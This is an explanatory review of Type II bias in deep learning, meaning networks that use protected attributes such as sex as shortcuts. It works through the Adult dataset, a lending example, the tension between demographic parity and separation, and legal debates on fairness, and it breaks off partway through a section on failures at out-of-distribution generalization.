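# Type II bias in deep learning: how neural networks come to use protected attributes as shortcuts

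## What Type II bias is and how it differs from unequal accuracy

Type II bias is a dependence between a neural network's predictions and a protected attribute of the people it makes predictions about. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following written rules, and a protected attribute is a property such as sex, race or age that should not affect the decision. A lending model that approves men more often than women has Type II bias. In Type I bias, by contrast, a model works better for some groups than for others, as when a face recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) introduced both names. Researchers usually attribute Type II bias to the training data. If some combinations of label and attribute are much more common than others, the network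 can learn to use the attribute as a shortcut for predicting the label, and it may keep using that shortcut where the two are unrelated.

### An association in a table of incomes

The Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods, contains an association of this kind. Each record describes one person, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Li and colleagues give these counts, to which the last column adds the percentages:

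| | Higher income | Lower income | Total | Share with higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,769 | 14,423 | 16,192 | 10.9% |
| Men | 9,918 | 22,732 | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| All | 11,687 | 37,155 | 48,842 | 23.9% |

(The paper's prose has women outnumbering men. Its own counts show the reverse, about two men to every woman.)

Here, the target Y is income, the protected attribute A is sex, and the prediction Ŷ is the label a model outputs. The four inner cells give the joint frequencies of Y and A, meaning how often each pair of income and sex occurs. For example, women with the higher income make up 3.6% of all records.

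If income and sex were independent, 23.9% of the women, or about 3,874, would have the higher income, the same share as in the whole dataset. Only 1,769 do, roughly 2,105 fewer, and because the totals are fixed, there is an equal surplus of men with the higher income. This departure from independence is the target-attribute association. The two-to-one ratio of men to women does not cause it, since the association would vanish if 24% of each sex had the higher income, even with that ratio unchanged.

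Training examples that follow the association are called aligned, and those that go against it are called conflicting. In Adult, the aligned examples are women with the lower income and men with the higher one, 24,341 people in all. There are slightly more conflicting examples, 24,501, because most men also have the lower income. A model that predicted income from sex alone would therefore be right about half the time, compared with 76% if it predicted the lower income for everybody. Sex is useful in Adult only for slightly adjusting predictions based on other information. In other datasets, the attribute can be nearly enough to predict the label by itself.

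A core feature predicts the target wherever people use the model. In the Adult dataset, education and weekly working hours are plausible core features. A shortcut predicts the target in the training data but not where people use the model. A standard example is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. A network can score well on these photographs by looking at the background, but it then misclassifies a landbird beside a lake.

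*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines shortcuts a little differently. It counts a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is real, as it is between waterbirds and water. The survey separates such "world-induced" correlations from "sampling-induced" ones, which come from how the data was collected. By its definition, a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on either kind. The distinction matters for a dataset like Adult, where the income gap between men and women may well persist in new records from the same population. Using sex would then still help the model predict income on those records, but it would fail on a population without the gap.

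A network can still use information about sex after the column for sex is deleted. Other features can carry the same information, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*.

### The two definitions

Li and colleagues define each bias by what an observer could measure. A model has Type I bias if, for some pair of groups a and a′ and some measure of performance d,

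|d(Ŷ, Y | A = a) − d(Ŷ, Y | A = a′)| > 0.

Here d compares predictions with true labels. It can be the accuracy, the error rate, the true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model labels positive), the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that it wrongly labels positive), or any of a long list of others. A model has Type II bias if, for some pair of groups,

|P(Ŷ | A = a) − P(Ŷ | A = a′)| > 0,

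that is, if the probability of some prediction differs between them.

Face recognition is their main example of Type I bias. The harm comes from the system's mistakes and from how unevenly they fall across groups. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a face recognition misidentification. Most involved Black people. Their example of Type II bias is a bank's loan system that approves one group more often than another.

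Only the first definition uses the true label Y. An auditor with a list of loan decisions and each applicant's sex can therefore test for Type II bias without knowing who would have repaid. Testing for Type I bias requires that knowledge, which nobody has for refused applicants.

Taken literally, both definitions count even a difference of one approval in a thousand as bias. In practice, researchers report the size of the gap. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Heritage*, a study of systems that read facial expressions, that minor deviations may be acceptable.

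Li and colleagues deliberately left causes out of both definitions, because researchers dispute the causes in some cases. A measured difference in predictions is therefore enough to establish Type II bias, but showing that a shortcut caused it requires separate evidence.

They suggest that Type I bias usually comes from having too few examples of a group, so that the network trains well on the majority and poorly on the rest. Type II bias, they think, usually comes from label frequencies that differ across groups. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use parallel terms for datasets, calling unequal group sizes "representational" bias and an association between label and group "stereotypical" bias, as when women are overrepresented among the happy faces and underrepresented among the angry ones.

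Men and women in Adult differ both in number and in the share who have the higher income, and either difference can be removed without removing the other. If men were discarded at random until 16,192 were left, the groups would be equal in size, but about 30% of the men and 11% of the women would still have the higher income. Men would still outnumber women if only men with the higher income were discarded until the rates matched.

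The proposed cause of Type I bias is less well supported than its neat formulation suggests. Li and colleagues themselves report that a classifier trained on equal numbers from all four cells of the Adult dataset was right about 85% of the time for women and 78% for men. They conjecture that some groups are harder to classify.

### Demographic parity and separation

Most of the fairness literature predates the two names and uses criteria, which are conditions a fair model should meet. Two of these criteria matter most here.

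Demographic parity, also known as independence, requires each prediction to be equally likely in every group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model gives a certain prediction. With two groups and two labels, this gap is the quantity used in the definition of Type II bias, and Li and colleagues classify it as a measure of Type II bias.

Separation, or equalized odds, requires that among people with the same true label, predictions do not depend on the attribute:

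P(Ŷ | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ | Y = y, A = a′) for every label y.

With two labels, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Li and colleagues class it under Type I bias because both rates measure performance. They also put equal opportunity there, a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) uses university admissions to show how demographic parity differs from equal opportunity. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate for all applicants of each gender, while equal opportunity requires this only among eligible applicants.

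A little algebra shows how the two criteria are related. Let p be the share of a group whose true label is positive, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The share of the group that the model labels positive is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

If separation holds, TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, and subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in p).

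In Adult, p differs by 19.5 percentage points between the sexes, so a perfect model, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, would have a parity gap of 19.5 points. It would have no Type I bias by any measure of performance, because it would make no mistakes, but it would still have Type II bias. A more typical model that found 80% of the high earners and wrongly flagged 10% of the low earners in each sex would have a gap of 13.6 points. The gap closes only if the groups have equal label rates or if the model is useless, with TPR equal to FPR. For two labels and two groups, this is the known incompatibility between independence and separation. Grazioso and colleagues extend it to problems with more labels, where both can hold under very specific conditions.

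By this definition, a model has Type II bias even when the difference it predicts between groups is real. Such dependence on a protected attribute is not necessarily unfair. Grazioso and colleagues observe that doctors would not want equal rates of diagnosis for a disease that is more common in one sex.

But if the test data are balanced, meaning that each group has the same share of positives, the difference in p is zero and a model that satisfies separation has no parity gap. Any gap must then come from unequal true or false positive rates. Experimenters often use balanced test sets because they rule out different shares of positives as the cause of a gap.

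Whether a model has one bias or both can depend on how performance is measured. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. A model approves 60 men, including all 50 who would repay, and 40 women, all of whom would repay. It wrongly approves ten men and wrongly refuses ten women, so its accuracy is 90% for both groups. The parity gap is 20 points, and the true positive rates are 100% for men and 80% for women. If performance means accuracy, the model has only Type II bias. The full definition also counts the true positive rate as a performance measure, so under that definition the model has both biases. Li and colleagues call the two biases unrelated partly because of a similar synthetic case, but they compared only accuracy, so the case supports only the narrower claim that Type II bias can occur when accuracy is equal. The perfect model on Adult shows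 more clearly that one bias can occur without the other.

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by including the true label in the definition of bias. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, defines bias as the information that predictions share with the attribute once the true label is known. A perfect model then has zero bias, while a model that uses background or sex to guess the label has some. Zero bias in this sense is equivalent to separation, and Mehta applies the definition to both protected attributes and spurious features. Results about this kind of bias do not carry over to Type II bias unless the test data are balanced.

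### Measuring the association in the data

The parity gap measures bias in a model. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) measure bias in the training data in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*. They use the conditional entropy H(Y|A), which they call bias strength. It is the uncertainty left about the target once the attribute is known. Despite the name, a lower value means a stronger bias, and zero means that the attribute determines the target.

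Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. For a label that a share p of people carry, it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

in units called nats. It is greatest when p is one half, at about 0.69, and falls to zero when everybody has the same label. For income in Adult, p is 0.239, which gives an H(Y) of about 0.55 nats. The same formula gives 0.345 for women alone and 0.614 for men alone. Weighting these by the two groups' shares of the records gives

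H(Y|A) = 0.332 × 0.345 + 0.668 × 0.614 ≈ 0.52 nats.

Knowing a person's sex thus removes about 0.025 nats of uncertainty about their income, less than 5% of the total. By this measure, sex and income are weakly associated in the Adult dataset, although the higher income is nearly three times as common among men as among women. Both descriptions are correct because the ratio compares two rates, while the reduction in entropy measures how much knowing a person's sex improves a guess about their income.

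The name "bias strength" can mislead, because a rare label also lowers H(Y|A), since it is easy to predict for anyone. If 2% of men and 2% of women carry a label, it has no association with sex, yet its H(Y|A) is about 0.10 nats, far below Adult's 0.52. The effect is milder in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, where 24% of the women and 2% of the men have blond hair. Li and colleagues report an H(Y|A) of 0.36 nats for this label. The percentages imply an H(Y) of only about 0.42, so much of the distance from the maximum of 0.69 comes from the rarity of blond hair. The association accounts for only the difference between H(Y) and H(Y|A), about 0.06 nats.

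H(Y|A) therefore measures association only when H(Y) is held fixed. Mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), is a better measure for comparing datasets. In their Adult experiments, the 2023 team kept both labels equally common, so H(Y) stayed at 0.69 and any fall in H(Y|A) reflected a stronger association.

### Where the terms come from

The terms Type I and Type II bias come from *Fairness and Disentanglement* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025), a review of 415 papers. Its authors searched the titles of papers from four conferences up to February 2025 for "bias" or "fair", then followed citations in both directions. They classified each paper by the problem it addressed and how it tested its solution, counting 253 papers under Type I, 284 under Type II and 25 surveys. The Type I and Type II counts overlap because some papers address both.

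Li and colleagues found that papers often confused the two biases. The same phrase, such as "gender bias", meant unequal accuracy in some papers and dependence on sex in others. Several papers cited the wrong problem as their motivation, opening with the uneven accuracy of face recognition and then proposing a way to reduce dependence on an attribute, or the reverse. Others evaluated their methods for reducing Type II bias by gaps in true and false positive rates, which Li and colleagues consider unsuitable because those gaps don't account for the association in the training data. The review supports these criticisms with examples, so it is better evidence that the confusion exists than of how common it is.

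Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) independently found similar evidence in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*. They statistically analyzed the vocabulary in 6,520 abstracts and found that the meaning of "bias" varied widely. Some authors even used it for a tunable parameter, without implying harm.

Older names for Type II bias include "sensitive attribute bias", "task bias" and "spurious correlation". "Spurious correlation" is broader, since it also covers features that are not legally protected, such as backgrounds and textures, and it often refers to the pattern in the data rather than the model's behaviour. Type I bias has been called "minority group bias", "dataset bias" and "bias as underrepresentation". In biometrics, the standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers "demographic differentials", a term that *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition*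 (2025) also uses.

The new names do not seem to have caught on yet. Mehta writes of violations of conditional independence, and Grazioso and colleagues group their measures under the field's older terms, independence and separation. One reason may be that the new names are easy to confuse with Type I and Type II errors in statistics. A Type I error is a false positive, such as an alarm without a fire, and a Type II error is a false negative, such as a fire without an alarm. The two types of bias do not correspond to these two types of error. For example, if a medical test misses a disease more often in women than in men, its rate of Type II errors differs between the sexes, which is a Type I bias.

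## Why using the attribute pays in training and harms people at deployment

A model can get the best possible accuracy on its training data by using a protected attribute, then do worse than a simpler model once the attribute is no longer associated with the label. An example small enough to solve exactly shows where the gain in accuracy comes from and whom the model later harms.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

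Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. Half of the applicants would repay (Y = 1) and half would default (Y = 0). Half belong to group 1 (A = 1) and half to group 0 (A = 0). The lender also has one core signal x, such as a score based on income and debts. In both groups, x is normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean of +1 for applicants who would repay and −1 for those who would default. In the training data, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 would repay.

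The most accurate rule picks whichever label is more probable given x and A. Log-odds make this rule easy to find. They are the logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, so they are positive when repayment is more likely. Once the label is fixed, x has the same distribution in both groups, so Bayes' theorem splits the log-odds into a part from x and a part from A:

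log-odds = ln[p(x | Y = 1) / p(x | Y = 0)] + ln[P(Y = 1 | A) / P(Y = 0 | A)].

For these normal distributions, the first part is (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x. The second is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39, in group 1 and −1.39 in group 0. The lender should therefore approve applicants from group 1 when x is above −0.69 and applicants from group 0 only when x is above +0.69. About a third of all applicants have scores between the two cutoffs, where approval depends only on group.

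In group 1, this rule approves 95.5% of the people who would repay and rejects 62.1% of those who would default. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 95.5% + 0.2 × 62.1% = 88.8%, and by symmetry it is the same in group 0. A rule that ignored the group would approve everybody with x above zero and be right 84.1% of the time. Using the attribute adds 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, so ordinary training, which only minimizes the average loss, favours the rule that uses it. Gradient descent, the procedure that fits real networks, may arrive at this rule or at a cruder one. The gain shrinks as the core signal gets clearer. If the means were +2 and −2, a rule using x alone would be right 97.7% of the time, and the attribute would add only about half a percentage point.

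The rule also exaggerates the gap between the groups. Their repayment rates in the training data differ by 60 percentage points, but their approval rates under the rule differ by 68.

Now suppose the lender takes the same rule to a market where half of each group would repay, and nothing else changes. Accuracy drops to 78.8% in both groups, below the 84.1% that x alone still gives. For 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are:

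| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Either group, using x alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 477 | 310 | 421 |
| Would repay, refused | 23 | 190 | 79 |
| Would default, approved | 190 | 23 | 79 |
| Total approved | 667 (66.7%) | 333 (33.3%) | 500 (50%) |

Creditworthy people in group 0 bear most of the harm. The lender refuses 190 of them, more than twice as many as with x alone, while creditworthy people in group 1 do better than with x alone. The lender also approves 190 people in group 1 who will not repay, which costs the lender money and may leave them worse off. If the positive label were a disease, the model would miss 38% of the sick people in group 0 and raise a false alarm for 38% of the healthy people in group 1. The model is equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would miss these differences.

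The true positive rates were also 95.5% and 62.1% in the training data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same when the share of positives in a group changes, as long as people with a given group and label still have the same distribution of inputs. However, the share of people affected by the errors does change. The classifier wrongly refuses 7.6% of group 0 in training, because few of its members would have repaid, and 19% at deployment. The lender could therefore have foreseen the harm by comparing the groups' error rates on the training data.

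The rule can still be useful to the lender when the association weakens. If q is the share of applicants who follow the association (80% in training), the rule's accuracy is 62.1% + 33.4% × q. The rule is more accurate than x alone as long as q stays above about 66%. Its accuracy falls to 68.7% if the association reverses, so that 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0 would repay.

### How a parity gap follows from error rates

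When label and attribute are independent, each group has the same share p of positives, but the true and false positive rates may still differ. Write ΔTPR and ΔFPR for these differences between the groups. Subtracting one group's share of positive predictions, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, from the other's gives

parity gap = p × ΔTPR + (1 − p) × ΔFPR.

The parity gap is a weighted average of the two differences, with weights p and 1 − p. In the lending example, both differences are 33.4 points at deployment, so the parity gap is too. Because the gap is an average, at least one of the two rates must differ between the groups by at least as much as the gap. A parity gap on balanced data therefore always means a violation of separation. Asiaee and Aryan give a longer formula for groups with unequal shares of positives, which reduces to this one when the shares are equal.

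Accuracy combines the same two differences. A group's accuracy is p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), so

accuracy gap = p × ΔTPR − (1 − p) × ΔFPR.

Only the sign has changed, so the lender's rule can be equally accurate for both groups while approving twice as many people from one of them. A model can also have no parity gap but be less accurate for one group. Suppose half of each group is positive, and a model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in one group, but 80% and 20% in the other. It labels half of each group positive, but it is right 90% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second.

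Li and colleagues treat Type I and Type II bias as distinct. Under the formulas, this holds for accuracy, since either gap can be zero while the other is large. But their definition of Type I bias also covers true and false positive rates, so any model with Type II bias on balanced data also has Type I bias.

### Why separation makes a model robust

The rule that uses only x is right 84.1% of the time, however strong the association is. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) proves a general version of this. Anti-causal prediction means inferring a cause from its effects, as when a doctor diagnoses pneumonia from the changes it causes in a chest X-ray.

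In the causal graph, arrows run from both the label Y (pneumonia) and the attribute A (sex) to the input X (the X-ray). Pneumonia affects the X-ray only through certain features X*, such as signs of infection in the lungs. Neither pneumonia nor sex causes the other. They are associated because of something outside the graph's main arrows, such as where the images were taken.

The results need several assumptions:

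- Some function of the image must recover X*, although nobody has to know which function it is.
- Any combination of label and attribute that occurs at deployment must also occur in training.
- Only the association may change. The share of people with pneumonia stays fixed, and women with pneumonia, say, produce the same kinds of images everywhere.

Makar and D'Amour think this is plausible for pneumonia, because sex has little effect on how the disease looks in an X-ray. They do not think it holds for heart conditions, where age and disease interact because the conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults. The results also do not cover cases where the inputs cause the label, as when environmental exposures raise the risk of heart disease.

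Their first result is that separation gives a model equal risk, meaning equal average loss, under any association. To see why, divide a population into four cells by label and attribute, and let R_ay be the average loss among people with attribute a and label y. The overall risk is

risk = Σ_y P(Y = y) × [P(A = 0 | Y = y) × R_0y + P(A = 1 | Y = y) × R_1y].

Changing the association alters only the weights P(A | Y) inside the brackets. Under separation, people with the same label have the same distribution of predictions in both groups, so R_0y equals R_1y. An average of two equal numbers does not depend on the weights, so the risk stays the same. Makar and D'Amour apply separation to the predicted probabilities, which is stricter than applying it to the final yes or no. The converse also holds for yes-or-no predictions judged by their error rate. If the risk stays constant however the weights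 change, the error rates for each label must be equal across groups, so the predictions satisfy separation.

A model with equal risk can still have high risk. For example, a lender that approves everybody satisfies separation and makes the same number of mistakes under any association. The second result is that the best of all models with equal risk predicts the label from X* alone and satisfies separation. This model is less accurate on the training data than one that also uses the attribute, just as using x alone loses 4.7 points in the lending example. Makar and D'Amour argue that whether fairness conflicts with performance therefore depends on the population in which performance matters.

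### Why demographic parity pulls the other way

This best robust model violates demographic parity whenever the label and the attribute are associated. It satisfies separation, and any useful model that satisfies separation has a parity gap unless the groups have equal shares of positives. The rule that uses x alone has a parity gap of 41 points on the lender's training data and no gap once the association disappears.

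If the lender had to equalize approval rates on the training data, the most accurate rule would approve half of each group. Its cutoffs would be +0.71 for group 1 and −0.71 for group 0, almost the mirror image of the original cutoffs, and its training accuracy would be 68.3%. In the market without an association, this rule approves 33% of group 1 and 67% of group 0, so it has a large Type II bias in the opposite direction. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this problem is hard to avoid. A classifier that is better than chance in both groups can satisfy parity both before and after a change in base rates only if the rates change in one particular proportion.

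The conflict is specific to this kind of causal graph. In a graph where the attribute affects the inputs and the inputs cause the label, parity can be compatible with the best robust model. Makar and D'Amour credit this result to Veitch and colleagues.

They tested their theory on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept patients who definitely had pneumonia and patients with no finding, which left 21,232 studies, and set aside 30% of these for testing. For training, they removed healthy women until 30% of the patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. These figures imply that 79% of the women but only 4.5% of the men had pneumonia. In each of six test sets, 30% of the patients again had pneumonia, but the share of women among those with pneumonia and the share of men among the healthy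 were both set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

The study compared four ways of training the same image network, three of which penalized differences between men and women in the network's internal features. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random healthy one.

| Training | What the penalty compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
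| Ordinary | No penalty | Best on the 90% test set, but much worse as the association weakened or reversed |
| Aimed at parity | All men with all women | Used sex in the opposite direction |
| Aimed at separation | Men with women who have the same label | Still used sex, but less than ordinary training |
| Aimed at equal risk | Men with women, after reweighting the images to make sex and pneumonia independent | Used sex least; lost some performance on the 90% set and did better than ordinary training on the sets least like it |

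The second row shows a reversal, as the lending example would suggest. The models closer to separation also had more stable risk across the six test sets. A smaller parity gap did not always come with more stable risk. The model trained for parity had a smaller parity gap than the one trained for equal risk, but its risk varied more.

Training directly for separation worked less well than reweighting, which Makar and D'Amour attribute to small samples. The network was trained on batches of 64 images, and computing the separation penalty meant splitting each batch by label before comparing the sexes. At the frequencies they chose, an average batch contains only two men with pneumonia.

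The test sets differed only in the association, so the ordinary network's decline in performance is good evidence that it had used sex. But Makar and D'Amour created the association themselves and made it very strong. The experiment supports the theory in a case chosen to fit its assumptions, but provides little evidence of how often hospital data meet them.

### How far fairness and robustness are the same

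*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) draws a broader link between fairness and robustness from their definitions. If protected groups are treated as the environments that data come from, a model that is robust to "generalized label shift" satisfies equalized odds. This robustness requires the model's features to have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. That requirement is already a form of separation, so the result is sound but unsurprising.

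Mehta makes the stronger claim that a spurious correlation and a shortage of examples can reduce a model's accuracy in its worst group by the same amount. The paper measures the correlation by α = P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0) and, for balanced labels, equates it with an imbalance ratio of about (1 + α)/(1 − α). In the lending example, α is 0.6, which gives a ratio of 4. This matches group 1, where four people would repay for each one who would default, but the match follows arithmetically from the balanced groups and labels and is not evidence about accuracy.

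The proof meant to establish the link to accuracy makes a serious error by using Fano's inequality, which gives a lower limit on error, as if it gave an upper limit. For example, a model that approves every applicant has no bias by Mehta's definition, because its predictions do not depend on the group. On the lender's training data, the claimed limit would cap this model's worst error rate at 72%, but the model is wrong about 100% of the applicants who would default.

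Mehta's experiments do not support the claim either. Mehta reports that predicted differences in worst-group accuracy matched the observed ones to within one percentage point for six pairs of datasets, and lists the observed difference between CelebA and Adult as 3.7 points. But the paper also reports worst-group accuracies after ordinary training of 47.2% on CelebA and 71.2% on Adult, a difference of 24 points. Makar and D'Amour's narrower argument is a safer basis for linking fairness to robustness.

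### When the groups really differ

Suppose instead that the association persists at deployment. The positive label is a disease, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 actually have it wherever the model is used. Using the attribute then helps patients on the whole. Among 1,000 patients, half from each group, a model that uses the group misses 56 cases and raises 56 false alarms, compared with 79 of each for a model that uses x alone.

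Using the attribute does not help all patients. The model misses 18 of the 400 sick patients in group 1 instead of 63, but it misses 38 of the 100 sick patients in group 0 instead of 16. Sick patients in group 0 are worse off because the model uses their group's lower disease rate, even though that rate is correct. Someone who cares most about total errors will accept this, but someone who cares most about equal treatment of the sick may not.

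Demographic parity would be harder to defend here. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Zhao and Gordon that if a model satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. A group's rate of positive predictions can differ from its true rate of disease by no more than its error rate, because every excess or missing positive is a mistake. So if the prediction rates are equal and the true rates are 60 points apart, the two error rates must add up to at least 60 points. In the lending example, the rule that enforced parity had error rates that added up to 63 points.

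Petersen and colleagues also point out that parity can require unequal treatment of similar patients. If disease looks or occurs differently in two groups, a model can give both groups the same distribution of predictions only by treating them differently, as the lender's mirrored cutoffs do.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) consider methods that strip a protected attribute from a network's internal features. They conclude that if deployment is the same as training, such a method can't remove anything ordinary training would have used without losing information useful for the task. An ideal network picks up the attribute only if it helps predict the labels, and if deployment is the same as training, the attribute will help there too. One step of the proof assumes that features independent of the attribute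 must come from the signs of disease alone. The lender's parity rule is an exception, since its decisions use the group but are independent of it in training. When base rates differ, the conclusion holds without that step, because a model can't predict more disease in one group from features that have the same distribution in both.

### Three causes of dataset bias

Whether the attribute will still be useful at deployment depends on why it was useful in training. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort the causes into three types, each of which can be fair or unfair:

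- In a prevalence disparity, a condition is more common in one group. Older people have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, which is a legitimate reason for a model of brain scans to use age. In contrast, if people from some racial groups have less access to skin clinics, the clinics' records may show a difference in prevalence that comes from who was able to get an appointment.
- In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different. Breast cancer does so in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. An unfair case arises if clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease.
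- In an annotation disparity, the labels follow different standards. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports and does so less well in some languages than in others.

The lending example is a prevalence disparity. *No Fair Lunch* proposes a rough test for telling fair cases from unfair ones. If the link between attribute and label would disappear in an unbiased setting where people might use the model, the link is probably unfair. Like Makar and D'Amour's approach, this turns a question about fairness into one about a change in the data, but somebody still has to make an ethical judgement about what the unbiased setting looks like.

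Jones and colleagues stress that a fair and an unfair case can have exactly the same causal structure and look identical in the records. The lender's training data would be the same whether group 0 really repaid less often everywhere or the lender had collected an unrepresentative sample, so the lender can't tell from the data which is true. The rule that uses the group is right more often in the first case and less often in the second.

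When the disparity is unfair, *No Fair Lunch* favours measures such as demographic parity. The lending example shows that the choice of data for the measure also matters. The rule based on x alone satisfies parity in the unbiased market but fails it badly on the biased training data. Enforcing parity on that data gives the mirrored rule, which is unfair in the market.

Annotation disparities cause a different problem, because they undermine separation too. Suppose two groups are equally sick, but the records miss a quarter of the sick people in group 1 and none in group 0. A model that perfectly reproduces the records satisfies separation with respect to the recorded labels, but measured against true illness, its true positive rate is 75% in group 1 and 100% in group 0.

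Jones and Glocker tested almost this case. In eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, they mislabelled 25% of the positives in one group as negative, trained models on the result and tested them on correct labels. The damage depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart, for the reason given by

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) × p(a | x).

If the image reveals the group, the network can learn a separate rule for each group, including the wrong rule for the mislabelled one. Otherwise, it must learn one rule for both, and the correct labels from the other group reduce the effect of the wrong ones. Jones and Glocker measured how much images reveal the group by training networks to predict it. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUROC was below 0.9,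 and larger losses for the mislabelled group as it rose.

The lending example assumes that the lender knows each applicant's group for certain. The same formula implies that a network that can only guess the group from other inputs gains less from using the group and does less harm.

### The case for demographic parity

Separation is only as reliable as the labels, which in many social settings record past decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell start from this problem in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that predicts every label correctly always satisfies it. Separation is bias preserving, so a hiring model that perfectly copied the choices of prejudiced managers would satisfy it. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because a model that predicts every label correctly can fail it. Of 20 measures from a 2018 review,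 they count 13 as bias preserving, though two of these qualify only if a model can predict the labels perfectly without explicitly using the attribute.

Wachter and colleagues' main illustration is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted students' grades to fit their schools' past results. This capped the grades of strong students at schools with weak records, which disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. Wachter and colleagues observe that the system reproduced the historical pattern, as its designers intended. The authorities then corrected individual grades, but this did not address the inequality behind the schools' records.

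Here the difference between groups may well be real and persistent, so the test in *No Fair Lunch* could count it as fair. Wachter and colleagues would disagree. They argue that the purpose of EU non-discrimination law is substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that hold some groups back as well as treating individuals alike. Some of the tests that European courts use for indirect discrimination match demographic parity. Courts do not demand exact equality, but the organization must justify a disparity by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that readers who see no problem in existing inequality have no reason to accept their argument.

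The argument is strongest where a decision gives people an opportunity and the past affected who was qualified for it, as in hiring or university admission. It is weaker for diagnosis, because a patient gains nothing from a wrong result that evens out the totals between groups. Petersen and colleagues oppose parity for predicting disease but accept that it may be a suitable goal for distributing scarce resources or prioritizing patients.

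Even for opportunities, parity can hurt the people it should help. Wachter and colleagues warn that equal loan approval rates could mean lending to people who can't repay because past inequality has kept their wages low, and that the resulting bankruptcies would make the inequality worse. They prefer conditional parity, which requires equal rates among people who are similar on a chosen factor, such as salary. Someone must choose that factor openly and defend the choice.

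Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, studied how networks achieve parity. They trained networks on the CelebA photographs with a penalty on the parity gap, for 72 pairs of target and protected attribute. In 71 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to read from the network's last layer. For the task of predicting the dataset's label "attractive", they then approximated the fairest network by adding two outputs, one for the label and one for sex. When they replaced each person's sex output with a typical value for the other sex, up to 30% of the predictions changed. Retraining with a different random start changed only about 7%.

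These networks had learned to apply a different standard to each sex, much like the lender's mirrored cutoffs. Lohaus and colleagues argue that in the United States this would often be unlawful "disparate treatment". A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, even for affirmative action. EU law leaves more room for such corrections. The finding applies to methods that penalize predictions or change the training labels. Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that remove the attribute from the network's internal features, and they do not expect the finding to hold for them.

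## Why networks learn the attribute even when they do not need it

In the lending example, using the group improved accuracy because the score x was noisy. The gain shrank as the score became less noisy, and it would disappear with a perfect score. Yet networks rely on shortcuts even when core features predict the label perfectly. A bird's shape is enough to tell a waterbird from a landbird, but networks trained on the bird photographs still use the background. The extra information in a shortcut therefore can't fully explain why networks learn it, and part of the explanation must lie in how training works.

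### Easy tasks that models still fail

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for causes that remain when a task is as easy as possible. They set five constraints, each of which rules out a simpler explanation for failure:

- The core features predict the label perfectly.
- The core features have the same distribution in training and at deployment. Otherwise a model could fail just because the new examples were harder, such as photographs of half-hidden camels.
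- Among examples with the same label, the shortcut carries no information about the core features.
- The shortcut takes only two values in training, like a green or a yellow background.
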